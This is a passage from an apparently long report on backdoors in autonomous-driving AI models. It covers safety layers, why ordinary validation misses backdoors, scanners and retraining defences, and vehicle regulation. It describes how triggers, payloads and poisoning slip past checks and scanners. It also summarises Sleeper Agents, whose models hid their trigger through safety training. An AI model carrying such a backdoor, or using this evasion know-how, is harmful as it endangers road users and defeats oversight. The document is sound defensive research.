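A conventional planner with its own object detection can reject a dangerous suggestion and replace it. This is a version of the Simplex design. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes that design as a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a car, the vision-language model would be part of the untrusted controller.

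A planner gives less protection when it only refines the VLM's path, because a weak planner may mostly copy that path, as the results from Tian and colleagues suggest. A planner that generates its own candidate paths, like the one Peng and colleagues used, is more independent, although the VLM can still influence which one it picks.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) measures the effect of each layer of checks added around SparseDriveV2, a learned planner. It tests the system in the CARLA simulator on routes with unusual hazards.

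| Layers around the planner | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Rule-based check of each path | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| The same, with better detection of objects | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| The same, with a module that finds another way forward | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The rule-based check removed nearly four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car often had no alternative when the check rejected its path. A separate detection module, which compares camera and lidar data, reduced collisions and increased the number of successful routes. The last module uses a VLM to choose manoeuvres such as reversing or passing an obstacle. It increased both successful routes and collisions, and each choice took seconds.

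Simpler safeguards made the car less useful. On a subset of the routes, braking whenever the RSS distance was too short raised the planner's overall driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but cut its success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%. In one example with another braking filter, the car slowed soon enough but never got going again and ran out of time.

A safety layer can also make driving worse. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LMDrive, a driver built on a language model, on 16 CARLA routes with five runs of each. When they added a safety layer based on time to collision to a fine-tuned copy of the model, the driving score fell from 32.5 to 22.0. The score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, and the car did worse on both.

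The researchers also tried a monitor that compared the planned path with the turn the car was supposed to make. It detected no conflicts on any route, but its software constantly limited steering and throttle, which cut short some evasive manoeuvres. Carmakers therefore have to test the monitor and the driving system together, since a monitor can change how the car drives without raising an alarm.

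*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports the best result, though from a narrower test. A poorly trained driving policy averaged between 7 and 29 collisions in four simulated scenarios. With a filter that corrected unsafe commands, it had none. A filter can evidently make up for a very bad driving policy when its equations describe the hazards.

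None of these planners had a backdoor. They made ordinary errors, which often disappear as the scene changes, while a backdoor could repeat its payload for as long as the trigger is in view. The figures suggest that checks can stop most collisions, but an attacker who knows the checks' rules could choose a payload that satisfies them.

### The driver and the remote operator

A driver sees the road independently of the system and is the only safeguard in the list that needs no software, but may not have time to react. If the driver in the pedestrian example brakes one second after the car starts to accelerate, the car still hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. The average reaction time given with the full-size vehicle test is 2.5 seconds. In that time, a car at a steady 50 km/h travels 35 metres, which is 10 metres more than the distance to the pedestrian.

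Even a driver who is already steering may fail to prevent a crash. In *GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), an experienced driver collided in 7 of 20 simulated trials in which a pedestrian suddenly ran into the lane. Judged from its answers to the recorded scenes, the driving model DriveLM would have collided in 13 of 20. A driver who is only supervising should take longer to react than one already in control, because they must notice the danger, realise that the car is not handling it, and then move a foot to the brake.

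Drivers are a much better defence against slow payloads. If a car drifts towards the lane marking or loses speed on a clear road, the driver may have several seconds to correct it.

Remote operators can't react in time to help with either the pedestrian or a sudden swerve. They are mainly useful after a needless stop, when the car is standing in traffic and they can look at the images and tell it to go. They may also be the first to notice that several cars have stopped at the same kind of object.

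### Why the check has to be independent

A check that relies on the compromised model's scene description inherits its error. If the VLM wrongly describes the road as clear and the collision check uses that description, the check will treat accelerating as safe. Yuan and colleagues' backdoor, which changed red lights to green in a scene description, would get past a traffic-light rule in the same way.

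Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, work this out with probabilities. Suppose a safety layer guards an object detector, and an earlier processing step feeds the detector. Let f₁ be the chance that a detector fault reaches the driving decision, and f₃ the chance that a fault in the earlier step also corrupts the safety layer if it uses the same step. When the earlier step and the detector are both faulty, the chance of a bad driving decision is

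- 0, if the safety layer has its own data;
- f₁ · f₃, if it uses the earlier step's output.

With both chances at 0.9, sharing that one step raises the risk from 0 to 81%.

Bansal and colleagues' safety layer finds obstacles with a separate lidar algorithm that uses no machine learning. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. More distant obstacles must be taller for detection to be guaranteed, so the guarantee holds only up to a speed at which the car can still stop in time. It also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps out in front of the car. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing and adversarial road users as an open problem.

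The design lets the safety layer use lane lines from the machine-learning software, since lane detection does not feed the object detector. That is reasonable for accidental faults. But if one network produces both outputs, a backdoor in the part they share could corrupt the lanes and the objects together. Two models distilled from the same teacher could also have the same weakness, even if they run on separate computers.

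*GuardAD* uses separate perception software to identify hazards and checks the driving model's action against written rules, such as stopping at a red light. If the action breaks a rule, it adds a warning to the prompt and queries the same model again, so the correction still depends on that model. On a benchmark of accident scenes, this cut DriveLM's accident rate from 64% to 36%, as judged by another language model. Under three attacks on the model's inputs, it cut the rate from just over 80% to just over 50%.

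Those were not backdoor attacks. With a backdoored model, the trigger would still be in the picture during the second query, and the model could give the same payload again. When Zhang and colleagues forced a cautious action such as stopping instead, the accident rate fell further, to 29%, but the model's answers were worse than with no safeguard. Forcing the action has an advantage against a backdoor because the model does not choose it.

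The second query also takes time. On server hardware, DriveLM took an average of 1.77 seconds to answer with the safeguard and 1.36 seconds without it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 24.6 metres in 1.77 seconds, almost the whole distance to the pedestrian. Li and colleagues write in their survey of VLA safety that a slow safeguard can make a correct decision useless.

A check can also fail by predicting the future wrongly. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a model that confidently approves an unsafe action because it has predicted a harmless outcome. The poisoned video model in *BadDreamer*, which made a delivery rider vanish from the predicted scene, would be a dangerous safety check for the same reason.

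### A backdoor in the controller

Even a correct path from a trustworthy planner can end in a crash if the controller has a backdoor. In *BADControl* (USENIX Security, 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted backdoors in two classical types of controller that contain no neural network. One, the PID controller, sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Engineers tune the weights of these three terms, often using recorded data.

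The attacker alters some of the recordings used to tune the controller so that it overreacts when a car ahead speeds up and slows down at one particular rhythm. Without this trigger, the controller stays stable and keeps a safe distance. In one simulated case, each cycle of speeding up and slowing down took about 11 seconds. An ordinary car between the attacker and the victim copied the pattern, and the victim's cruise control amplified it. The victim then hit the car in between, while the attacker's car was undamaged.

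When the attacker accelerated and braked at up to 3 m/s², the attack caused a crash in 33% of simulations with the PID controller and 78% with the other controller type. With harder manoeuvres of 3.5 to 5 m/s², it caused a crash every time. The same manoeuvres never caused a crash with clean controllers. In lane-keeping tests, patches on the road made the backdoored cars swing over the line by 62% and 43% of their width, while clean cars stayed in their lane. On small robot cars, the attack worked in half of the runs with the gentlest manoeuvre and in every run with the other manoeuvres.

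An automated search for crashes caused one in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 runs with the other. The search always chose the action that brought the cars closer to a collision, whereas the backdoor needs the gap to widen first and then close quickly.

The victims could not take evasive action, which the *BADControl* paper acknowledges as a limitation. Emergency braking could have prevented some of the crashes or made them less severe. In the 11-second example, the cars collided at a speed difference of only about 19 km/h.

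A classical controller is much easier to inspect than a language model because it has only a few parameters. Engineers can calculate how strongly it amplifies each frequency and reject it if it amplifies one much more than the others. The paper's stronger defence limits this amplification during tuning, and the limit holds for any alteration of the data up to a chosen size. A simpler defence, which penalises large parameter values, worked for the PID controllers but did not help the other type in cruise control.

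### Braking for no reason

Sudden braking is the hardest payload for these safeguards to stop because most of them respond to danger by braking. A collision check that looks ahead does not flag a stop on an empty road. RSS generally holds the rear car responsible for keeping a safe distance, so the braking car breaks no RSS rule as long as it does not brake harder than b_max.

Needless braking can still cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 25 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds. To avoid a collision, the rear car would have to brake at about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the front car while travelling 43 km/h faster.

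A carmaker could require a second sensor to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes hard based on the model's output. It might limit unconfirmed braking to 3 m/s², and the rear car would then need to brake at only about 3.5 m/s² to stop in time. However, this limit would reduce protection when the model is right and the other sensors are wrong. If only the VLM recognised the pedestrian in the first example, braking at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h would end in a collision at about 24 km/h.

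Limiting how hard the car can brake in response to the language model is an awkward compromise, because developers add these models largely to recognise things that conventional perception misses. The limit could depend on the traffic behind, allowing harder braking when nobody is following. That would reduce the harm without requiring the software to decide whether the model's output is correct.

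### One update, a whole fleet

Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times, cars that run the same model share any backdoor in it. A single software update can spread the backdoor to all of them. Their safeguards usually come from the same carmaker, so a payload that gets past the checks in one car will probably get past them in the rest.

Releasing an update to a few cars first helps find ordinary faults, but it can miss a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger appears by chance once in a million hours of driving. A trial with 1,000 cars, each driven for 100 hours, has a 90% chance of missing it. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would encounter it about once a day. An attacker who controls the trigger can also wait until the trial is over.

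Driving experience with the previous version of a model is limited evidence that a new version is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that proving a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and they note that any change to the planning software restarts the count. Replacing a model's weights is a much larger change than editing a line of code, so it would restart the count too.

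A carmaker can limit the damage by updating the emergency braking software and the path checks separately from the model, so that one compromised release cannot replace them all. It can also keep the previous model ready to restore, but this works only if the backdoor arrived with the latest update. A backdoor in the base model may be present in every earlier version as well.

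## Finding and removing a backdoor before the model is deployed

Carmakers have good reason to look for a backdoor before release, because checks in the car can miss a payload that breaks none of their rules, and one software update can spread a backdoor to a whole fleet. They normally approve a model by scoring it on driving data it was not trained on, which is a poor way to find a backdoor.

### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

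A backdoored model scores about as well on clean data as a clean model because the attacker trains it to. Ni and colleagues made ten backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5, which scored between 62.87 and 63.09 on GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday pictures. The clean model scored 63.28, but a company that had bought one of the backdoored versions would have no clean copy to compare it with.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* compares clean and backdoored models on seven measures, at two model sizes and three poisoning rates. The graffiti attack raised the score in 29 of the 42 comparisons. The four BLEU measures, which score overlap with reference answers, rose every time, so a tester who judged the models by BLEU would have preferred the backdoored one. ROUGE-L and CIDEr fell every time.

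Scores on ordinary test data would expose a backdoor if the data contained the trigger often enough. If a trigger appears by chance once every N miles on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in M miles is 1 − e^(−M/N), so a 95% chance requires about 3N miles. One strange output could be mistaken for an ordinary error, so the table also gives the distance for three encounters. The trigger frequencies in the table are hypothetical.

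| Trigger appears by chance once every | Miles for a 95% chance of one encounter | Miles for a 95% chance of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 6.3 million |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 630 million |

The last row is well beyond the 170 million driverless miles Waymo had reported by December 2025. The same arithmetic applies to recorded scenes. If one scene in a million contains the trigger, a test set of 1,000 scenes has a 0.1% chance of including it. An attacker can make the trigger rarer still by combining two cues. If each appears independently in one scene in 10,000, they appear together in one in 100 million.

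Ni and colleagues used an image-editing model to add trigger objects to street pictures, and a carmaker could do the same to look for backdoors. Adding each of 1,000 kinds of object, in 10 colours, to 100 scenes would make a million pictures. One processor could test them all in under five days at 0.41 seconds per answer, the speed of Tian and colleagues' in-car VLM. Ni and colleagues did not try this search, but it would have a good chance of exposing a backdoor with a trigger as simple as the balloon. Testing every pair of the 10,000 coloured objects in the same way would take the processor about 65 years and would still miss triggers that are not objects, such as the movement of nearby cars.

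### Screening the training data

Screening is meant to find poisoned samples before the model learns from them. The simplest method is to look for labels that don't fit the scene, such as a recommendation to accelerate towards a pedestrian. This can work when the attacker has changed the labels, but a clean-label attack leaves them correct. In *BadDreamer*, for instance, every frame the video model had to predict was genuine footage.

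Reading samples by hand does not scale well. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor text models. If 250 of the 3.7 million reasoning traces used to train NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super were poisoned, reviewers who read 2,000 traces at random would have an 87% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones. They would have to read about 44,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise it.

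Newer methods examine the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input as it writes. BYE looks for samples where attention concentrates abnormally on a small region, as it might on a trigger. TCAP looks for an unusual split of attention among the standing instructions, the picture and the user's question.

In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested both methods, BYE and TCAP, on three VLMs with 8 billion parameters each. For each attack, they made 72 poisoned models, 24 from each VLM. BYE detected 68 of the 72 when the trigger was a small patch on the picture, but only 24 when it was a change in the picture's colours, perhaps because a colour change has no single region for the model's attention to concentrate on. TCAP detected 32 of the models with the colour trigger. For BadToken, an attack by Yuan and colleagues that changed red lights to green in a scene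 description, BYE detected 61 and TCAP detected 8.

These figures may understate what BYE and TCAP can do, because they come from the developers of a competing method, who had to adapt each screening method to classify whole models. A more basic limitation is that screening requires the training data, which a company that buys a finished model doesn't have. Screening also can't detect a backdoor that an attacker adds by editing the weights directly, because this leaves no trace in the data.

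### Scanning the finished model

A scanner examines the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, was built for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. This search is much harder with a VLM because its answers aren't limited to a fixed list.

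HalluProbe looks for a side effect of poisoning. Training on many samples that contain the attacker's target word makes the model favour that word in general. The picture normally overrides this bias, so the scanner weakens the picture to expose the bias.

1. The scanner takes 100 ordinary photographs and adds heavy noise to a copy of each.
2. The model describes each photograph, with its word choices pushed towards whatever the noise makes more likely.
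3. The model describes each photograph again, with its choices pushed the other way, towards what the clear picture supports.
4. The scanner collects the words that appear only in the first description, and measures how much more frequent the commonest is than the second commonest.

In the second step, each candidate word gets the score

(1 + λ) · ℓ(word, noisy picture) − λ · ℓ(word, clear picture),

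where ℓ is the model's raw score for the word and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls the strength of the push. Suppose "skier" scores 9 with the clear picture and 5 with the noisy one, while "dog" scores 3 and 4. The formula gives "skier" 2 × 5 − 9 = 1 and "dog" 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, so the model writes "dog". In one of the paper's examples, a backdoored model described a skier and a tennis player as dogs.

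A clean model also makes mistakes on noisy pictures, but its mistakes vary. If the most common leftover word makes up 6% of the pool and the next makes up 2%, the gap is 0.04. This is above the researchers' threshold of 0.023, so the scanner flags the model. The table shows how many of the 72 poisoned models each scanner caught.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | HalluProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 70 | 71 |
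| Change of colours | 18 | 61 |
| BadToken | 26 | 66 |
| Several triggers and targets | 20 | 68 |

Across all six attacks in the study, HalluProbe caught 405 of 432 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 5 of 72 clean ones. The accuracy above 90% stated in the abstract is correct on average, but accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 97.9% across individual combinations of model and attack.

A false alarm rate of 7% matters if backdoors are rare. If one in 1,000 models on a public hub had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 74 clean models for every backdoored one it caught. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further but is not enough on its own to reject a supplier.

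HalluProbe is practical for a carmaker that has the model's weights. It needs neither the training data nor the trigger, and scanning one of the models took 32 minutes. However, every attack in the study replaced one word with another, such as "person" with "dog" or "car" with "truck". The method might catch a backdoor that swaps "red" for "green", but it is less clear whether it would catch one that gives bad advice in varied wording, as Ni and colleagues' backdoor does. If a VLA outputs only a trajectory, there are no words for the method to count. It might also flag a clean driving model that has learned to write "slow down" in most answers.

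Guo and colleagues did not test clean-label attacks, but suggest that checks on live inputs may work better against them. They also did not test against an attacker who knows about the scanner and trains the model to hide its bias.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner for text models that exploits the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training samples. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce them, picks out recurring pieces of text as possible triggers, and checks whether any of these causes the unusual attention and output patterns typical of an active backdoor. It recovered working triggers from a range of language models without being given the trigger or the payload.

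This scanner could suit a system like DiLu, which gives its language model a written description of the scene. Because the scanner searches for text, it would not reconstruct a visual trigger such as a balloon, though a VLM might still reproduce some of the poisoned answers it had learned.

AI agents may offer a more general approach. One agent flagged all of Dabholkar and colleagues' edited VLMs, but that test covered edits to the weights, not backdoors planted through training.

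### Filtering odd words

A filter is meant to keep the trigger from reaching the model, but it leaves the backdoor in place. Jiao and colleagues tested a filter called ONION on their backdoored GPT-3.5 models in the city driving test. ONION scores how out of place each word looks in its sentence and deletes the highest-scoring words.

| Words deleted | Word trigger: attack success | Word trigger: accuracy | Scene trigger: attack success | Scene trigger: accuracy | Time |
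|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% | 1× |
| 1 | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% | 7.9× |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 80% | 64% | 8.0× |
| 10 | 24% | 64% | 76% | 60% | 7.7× |

Deleting ten words with ONION stopped most of the word attacks, but accuracy on ordinary scenes fell by ten percentage points. That is five answers out of 50, so the true drop could be larger or close to zero. The deletions probably do some harm, because ONION also removes unusual words that describe real hazards. They barely affected the scene trigger, because a sentence about a rubbish bin in the road contains no unusual words.

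The time hardly depends on the number of deletions, so most of it is probably spent scoring the words. If a filter slowed a 0.41-second answer by the same factor, the answer would take over three seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 44 metres in that time.

Filtering makes more sense for a retrieval memory, because a carmaker could filter all the stored cases once, before release, when speed doesn't matter. Jiao and colleagues' memory attack hides its trigger word in one of these cases. An engineer could review the suspicious words instead of having them deleted automatically. Jiao and colleagues did not test this.

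One defense tested was adding harmless cases to the prompt alongside one poisoned case. With two harmless cases, PaLM2 mostly returned to correct decisions. GPT-3.5 still followed the trigger almost every time even with ten harmless cases, so this protection depends heavily on the model.

Text filters don't stop a trigger in a picture. An alternative called ToT rewords the question and checks whether the answer changes as it normally would, because a model whose backdoor is active tends to give the same answer however the question is worded. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, ToT detected 71 of 72 models with a patch trigger but only 47 of 72 with a colour trigger. The researchers had to supply inputs containing the trigger, which a carmaker usually can't do before release.

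### Further training on clean data

Developers can retrain a model to try to remove a backdoor they haven't found. Ni and colleagues retrained their backdoored LLaVA-1.5 on between 600 and 3,000 clean pictures from the rear cameras of nuScenes cars. The football backdoor generally weakened as the number of pictures grew and had almost disappeared at 3,000. They tested only this model and this trigger.

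The researchers consider this defence infeasible for companies that rely on outside models, but judging by their own numbers, it seems to require only modest effort. The defence used 3,000 training samples, half as many as the attack. At the attack's batch size of 64, one pass through 3,000 pictures takes only 47 updates to the model. Writing the correct answers by hand would take 100 hours at two minutes per picture, and a trusted model could do much of that labelling.

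The claim holds for a company that can't get at the weights, such as when the supplier runs the model remotely. A company with the weights can retrain the model but can't tell whether the retraining has worked. Ni and colleagues knew to test with footballs, but a carmaker would not know what to look for. It would also have to repeat the work after each update from the supplier.

Other experiments suggest that 3,000 samples will often be too few.

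| Study | Backdoor | Clean training | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Football, in a VLM's driving advice | 3,000 pictures | About 0% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Rare phrase, in an LLM choosing a lane | A small clean set | 58%, down from 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Swapped word in a VLM's description | 2,000 pictures | 87% |
| An and colleagues | Object in view of a robot arm | 10,000 training steps | 56% and 68% on two sets of tasks |

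In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on ordinary lane choices was 100% before and after the retraining, so a company that checked only that accuracy would not have noticed that the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known case of a backdoor that survived retraining. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

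Adversarial training, one of the methods the researchers tried, made the backdoor harder to detect. They searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

Jiao and colleagues' version of adversarial training cut the attack success rate to zero because they trained the model on inputs that contained the real trigger phrase, paired with correct decisions. The two results suggest that knowing the trigger matters more than the amount of retraining. Microsoft's scanner tries to recover the trigger, so it could help with removal as well as detection. HalluProbe can reveal the attacker's target word but not the trigger.

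Studies since 2024 have not settled how long backdoors last through clean retraining. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that they faded at uneven speeds in text models, and the table shows attack success rates from about 0% to 87% in models that work from images. The differences may come from the strength of the original attack, the size of the model or how closely the clean data matched the task. None of these studies varied all three in a driving model. For now, a carmaker should treat clean retraining as a way to lower the risk, not as proof that a model is safe.

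### Searching a model that has many versions

Scanning takes much more work if the model can change its own structure. A supernet is a neural network that contains many smaller networks, called subnetworks, which share its weights. A car could switch to a slower, more accurate subnetwork in a storm and a faster one on a clear day. Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) showed in *VillainNet* that an attacker can hide a backdoor in one subnetwork or a few similar ones.

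Ordinary poisoning spreads through the shared weights, so testing any subnetwork reveals it. The VillainNet attack adds a penalty during training when subnetworks other than the target respond to the trigger, and the penalty grows with their distance from the target. The researchers measured distance in three ways: by amount of computation, by structure and by share of weights in common.

Researchers poisoned supernets that classify small pictures, including traffic signs. The attack succeeded 75% to 99.9% of the time in the targeted subnetworks. To estimate how hard the backdoor is to detect, they poisoned a traffic-sign supernet in 12 different ways and sampled 1,000 subnetworks each time. Between 4 and 67 of the 1,000 showed the backdoor. A defender picking subnetworks at random would need to test 66 on average to find one, and 250 in the hardest case.

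These are averages, so a defender who stopped there could easily miss the backdoor. In the hardest case, a 95% chance of finding it would require about 750 tests. These tests also require the trigger, because the researchers identified affected subnetworks by showing them triggered pictures. Without it, a defender would have to run a full scan on each subnetwork. If each scan took 32 minutes, as HalluProbe's did on a VLM, 66 scans would take about 35 hours and 750 would take nearly 17 days.

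A supernet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks, and testing that many at one a second would take about 300 billion years. Testers can instead sample subnetworks at random, and the number of samples they need depends on the share of subnetworks with the backdoor, not on the total. A carmaker could also restrict the car to a short list of subnetworks and test every one. Scanning 20 subnetworks for 32 minutes each would take less than 11 hours.

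Georgia Tech's announcement of the work, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, makes much stronger claims. It describes attackers taking over a self-driving taxi and threatening its passengers, and a flaw that can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI. The experiments involved no vehicle and no language model. Their trigger was a coloured square added to the picture, and their payload was a wrong label. They are good evidence that switchable networks take a lot of work to check, but that finding applies only to cars that use such networks.

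### The defences side by side

| Defence | Access needed | Evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring on clean data | Use of the model | Backdoored models scored level with clean ones, or higher on most measures in the graffiti study | Nearly any backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test data |
| Adding possible trigger objects to test scenes | Use of the model | None of these studies tested it as a defence | Combinations of objects, and triggers that are not objects |
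| Screening training data (BYE, TCAP) | Training data and a model trained on it | BYE caught 68 of 72 patch backdoors, but 24 of 72 colour ones | Backdoors edited into the weights, and probably many clean-label attacks |
| HalluProbe | Weights and output scores | Caught 405 of 432 poisoned VLMs and flagged 5 of 72 clean ones | Possibly varied wording, and payloads that contain no words |
| Microsoft's text scanner | Weights | Recovered working triggers from a range of language models | Triggers that are objects in a picture |
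| Deleting odd words (ONION) | Text input to the model | Cut the word attack from 100% to 24%, with accuracy down from 74% to 64% | Scene triggers, which still worked in 76% of cases |
| Retraining on clean data | Weights and correctly labelled data | Attack success rates from about 0% to 87% afterwards | Backdoors that survive, which the company can't measure without the trigger |
| Retraining with the known trigger | Weights and the trigger | Cut Jiao and colleagues' word attack to 0% | Any trigger that the defender has not found |
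| Sampling subnetworks of a supernet | Weights, and the trigger or a scanner | 66 tests on average to find a VillainNet backdoor, and 250 in the hardest case | A backdoor in subnetworks that the sample leaves out |

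## What vehicle rules require of model makers and carmakers

A backdoor usually doesn't change a model's test scores, so whether carmakers look for one may depend on the law. In Europe, Japan and many other markets, a government authority must approve each vehicle type before the carmaker can sell it, a process called type approval. Many of the technical requirements come from the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the United States, carmakers instead certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can act later if it finds a defect.

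| Rule | Where it binds | Duty closest to looking for a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | The EU, Japan and other countries that apply it | Assess all relevant cyber risks, including those from suppliers |
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | The same | Protect each update and assess its effect on the approval |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Probably from January 2027, for Level 3 and above | Show with test evidence that the system is safe |
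| ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Nowhere by themselves | Analyse threats, and check datasets |
| EU AI Act | The EU, but mostly not for cars | Guard against poisoned data and models |
| US connected-vehicle rule | The US | Certify that the software has no Chinese or Russian supplier |
| Chinese standards | China, in stages from 2026 | Manage cyber risks and show that the system is safe |

### Cybersecurity under Regulation 155

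UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, applies to nearly all new cars, at any level of automation. A carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, manage risks from suppliers, and test its protections before approval.

An annex lists threats that every carmaker must consider. Three entries could cover a backdoor in a driving model.

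| Threat in the annex | What it could cover | Required protection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone manipulates software before an intact update process begins | Weights altered in the company's storage | Secure update procedures |
| A supplied part contains software "engineered to enable an attack" | A bought-in model with a backdoor | Good practice in software and hardware development |
| Staff abuse their access to back-end servers | An insider who edits the weights | Security controls on those servers |

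The entry on supplied parts best fits a purchased model, but the protection it requires is vague. The annex adds testing "with adequate coverage" for ordinary software bugs, but not for software built to enable an attack.

R155 does not mention training data or AI models. Poisoned driving recordings fit the annex worst, because the attacker never touches the car's software and the developer's own training creates the backdoor. But the carmaker must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an engineer who knows about backdoors has a legal reason to look for one. The approval authority might not alert engineers who don't know about them, because its staff check documents and test a sample of the protections, focusing on risks that the carmaker's assessment rated as high. If the carmaker rated its driving model as low risk, the tests may never cover it.

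These duties all fall on the carmaker. A company that publishes a model has none under R155 unless a contract passes them on, and a carmaker that downloads weights from an anonymous account has no such contract.

### Updates under Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), or R156, covers software updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, carmakers must assess whether each update, including those a workshop installs by cable, affects the type approval. UL's *Software Update Management Systems* adds that carmakers must protect the integrity of updates, give software versions identification numbers, and be able to restore the earlier version if an installation fails.

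These measures ensure that the car receives the file the carmaker meant to send. Backdoored weights that the carmaker unknowingly approved will still install without error.

R156 also requires suitable processes for verifying and validating software, but the carmaker chooses the tests. A UN working paper, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and a controlled update. Even under that reading, the carmaker can repeat the same validation on data that doesn't contain the trigger.

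### The new regulation on automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UNECE forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules take two legal forms. A UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, while a global technical regulation is a non-binding template for countries such as the US, China and Canada.

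The binding version, Regulation 185 (R185), was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* counts 62 members, so blocking R185 would take 13 objections. The members that voted in June were unanimous, so it will very probably enter into force at the end of January 2027.

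R185 covers Level 3 and above. Level 2 driver assistance falls under R171, so R185 does not cover a VLM that helps steer a Level 2 car, but R155 and R156 still apply.

Under R185, a carmaker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The carmaker does this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which the authority reviews. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests.

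Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on testing. Foretellix sells software for meeting these requirements, so it has an interest in stressing how demanding they are. The tests must give "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions, including normal driving, near-crashes and failures such as a broken sensor. A person carrying a balloon is foreseeable, but so are millions of other sights. The carmaker has to propose its own coverage measure and target. None of the quoted paragraphs concerns training data or hidden behaviour.

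R185 gives an assessor more room to ask about backdoors than R155 does, because the safety case has to justify trusting the whole system. An assessor could ask what evidence rules out a planted fault in a model bought from a supplier. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN task force is reviewing R185's provisions on cybersecurity and software, so the requirements may change.

### Standards that carmakers can choose to follow

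ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the main industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity. It is not law, but UNECE cites it in a footnote to R155 as an example of the knowledge that an approval authority's staff need. The standard describes how to analyse threats and how a carmaker and its suppliers should divide cybersecurity work. A language model bought from a supplier would count as a supplied component, but the standard has no specific method for checking the model or its training data.

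ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. This one gives detailed guidance on how to specify, check and maintain datasets. It focuses mainly on accidental errors, such as missing night scenes or wrong labels. A team following it might notice crude poisoning but could easily miss a clean-label attack.

### Why the EU AI Act mostly passes cars by

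The EU AI Act comes closest to describing backdoor attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be protected, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate their training data ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). These two categories cover most of the ways a backdoor can enter a driving model.

Article 2, however, exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Until it does, a carmaker has no direct duty under Article 15 to guard against a poisoned model.

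The Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models, which can include the maker of a base model, to document their models for the businesses that build on them, although many open-source models are exempt. Makers of the most powerful models must also carry out adversarial testing, but this requirement probably wouldn't cover a small VLM on a public hub.

### The United States

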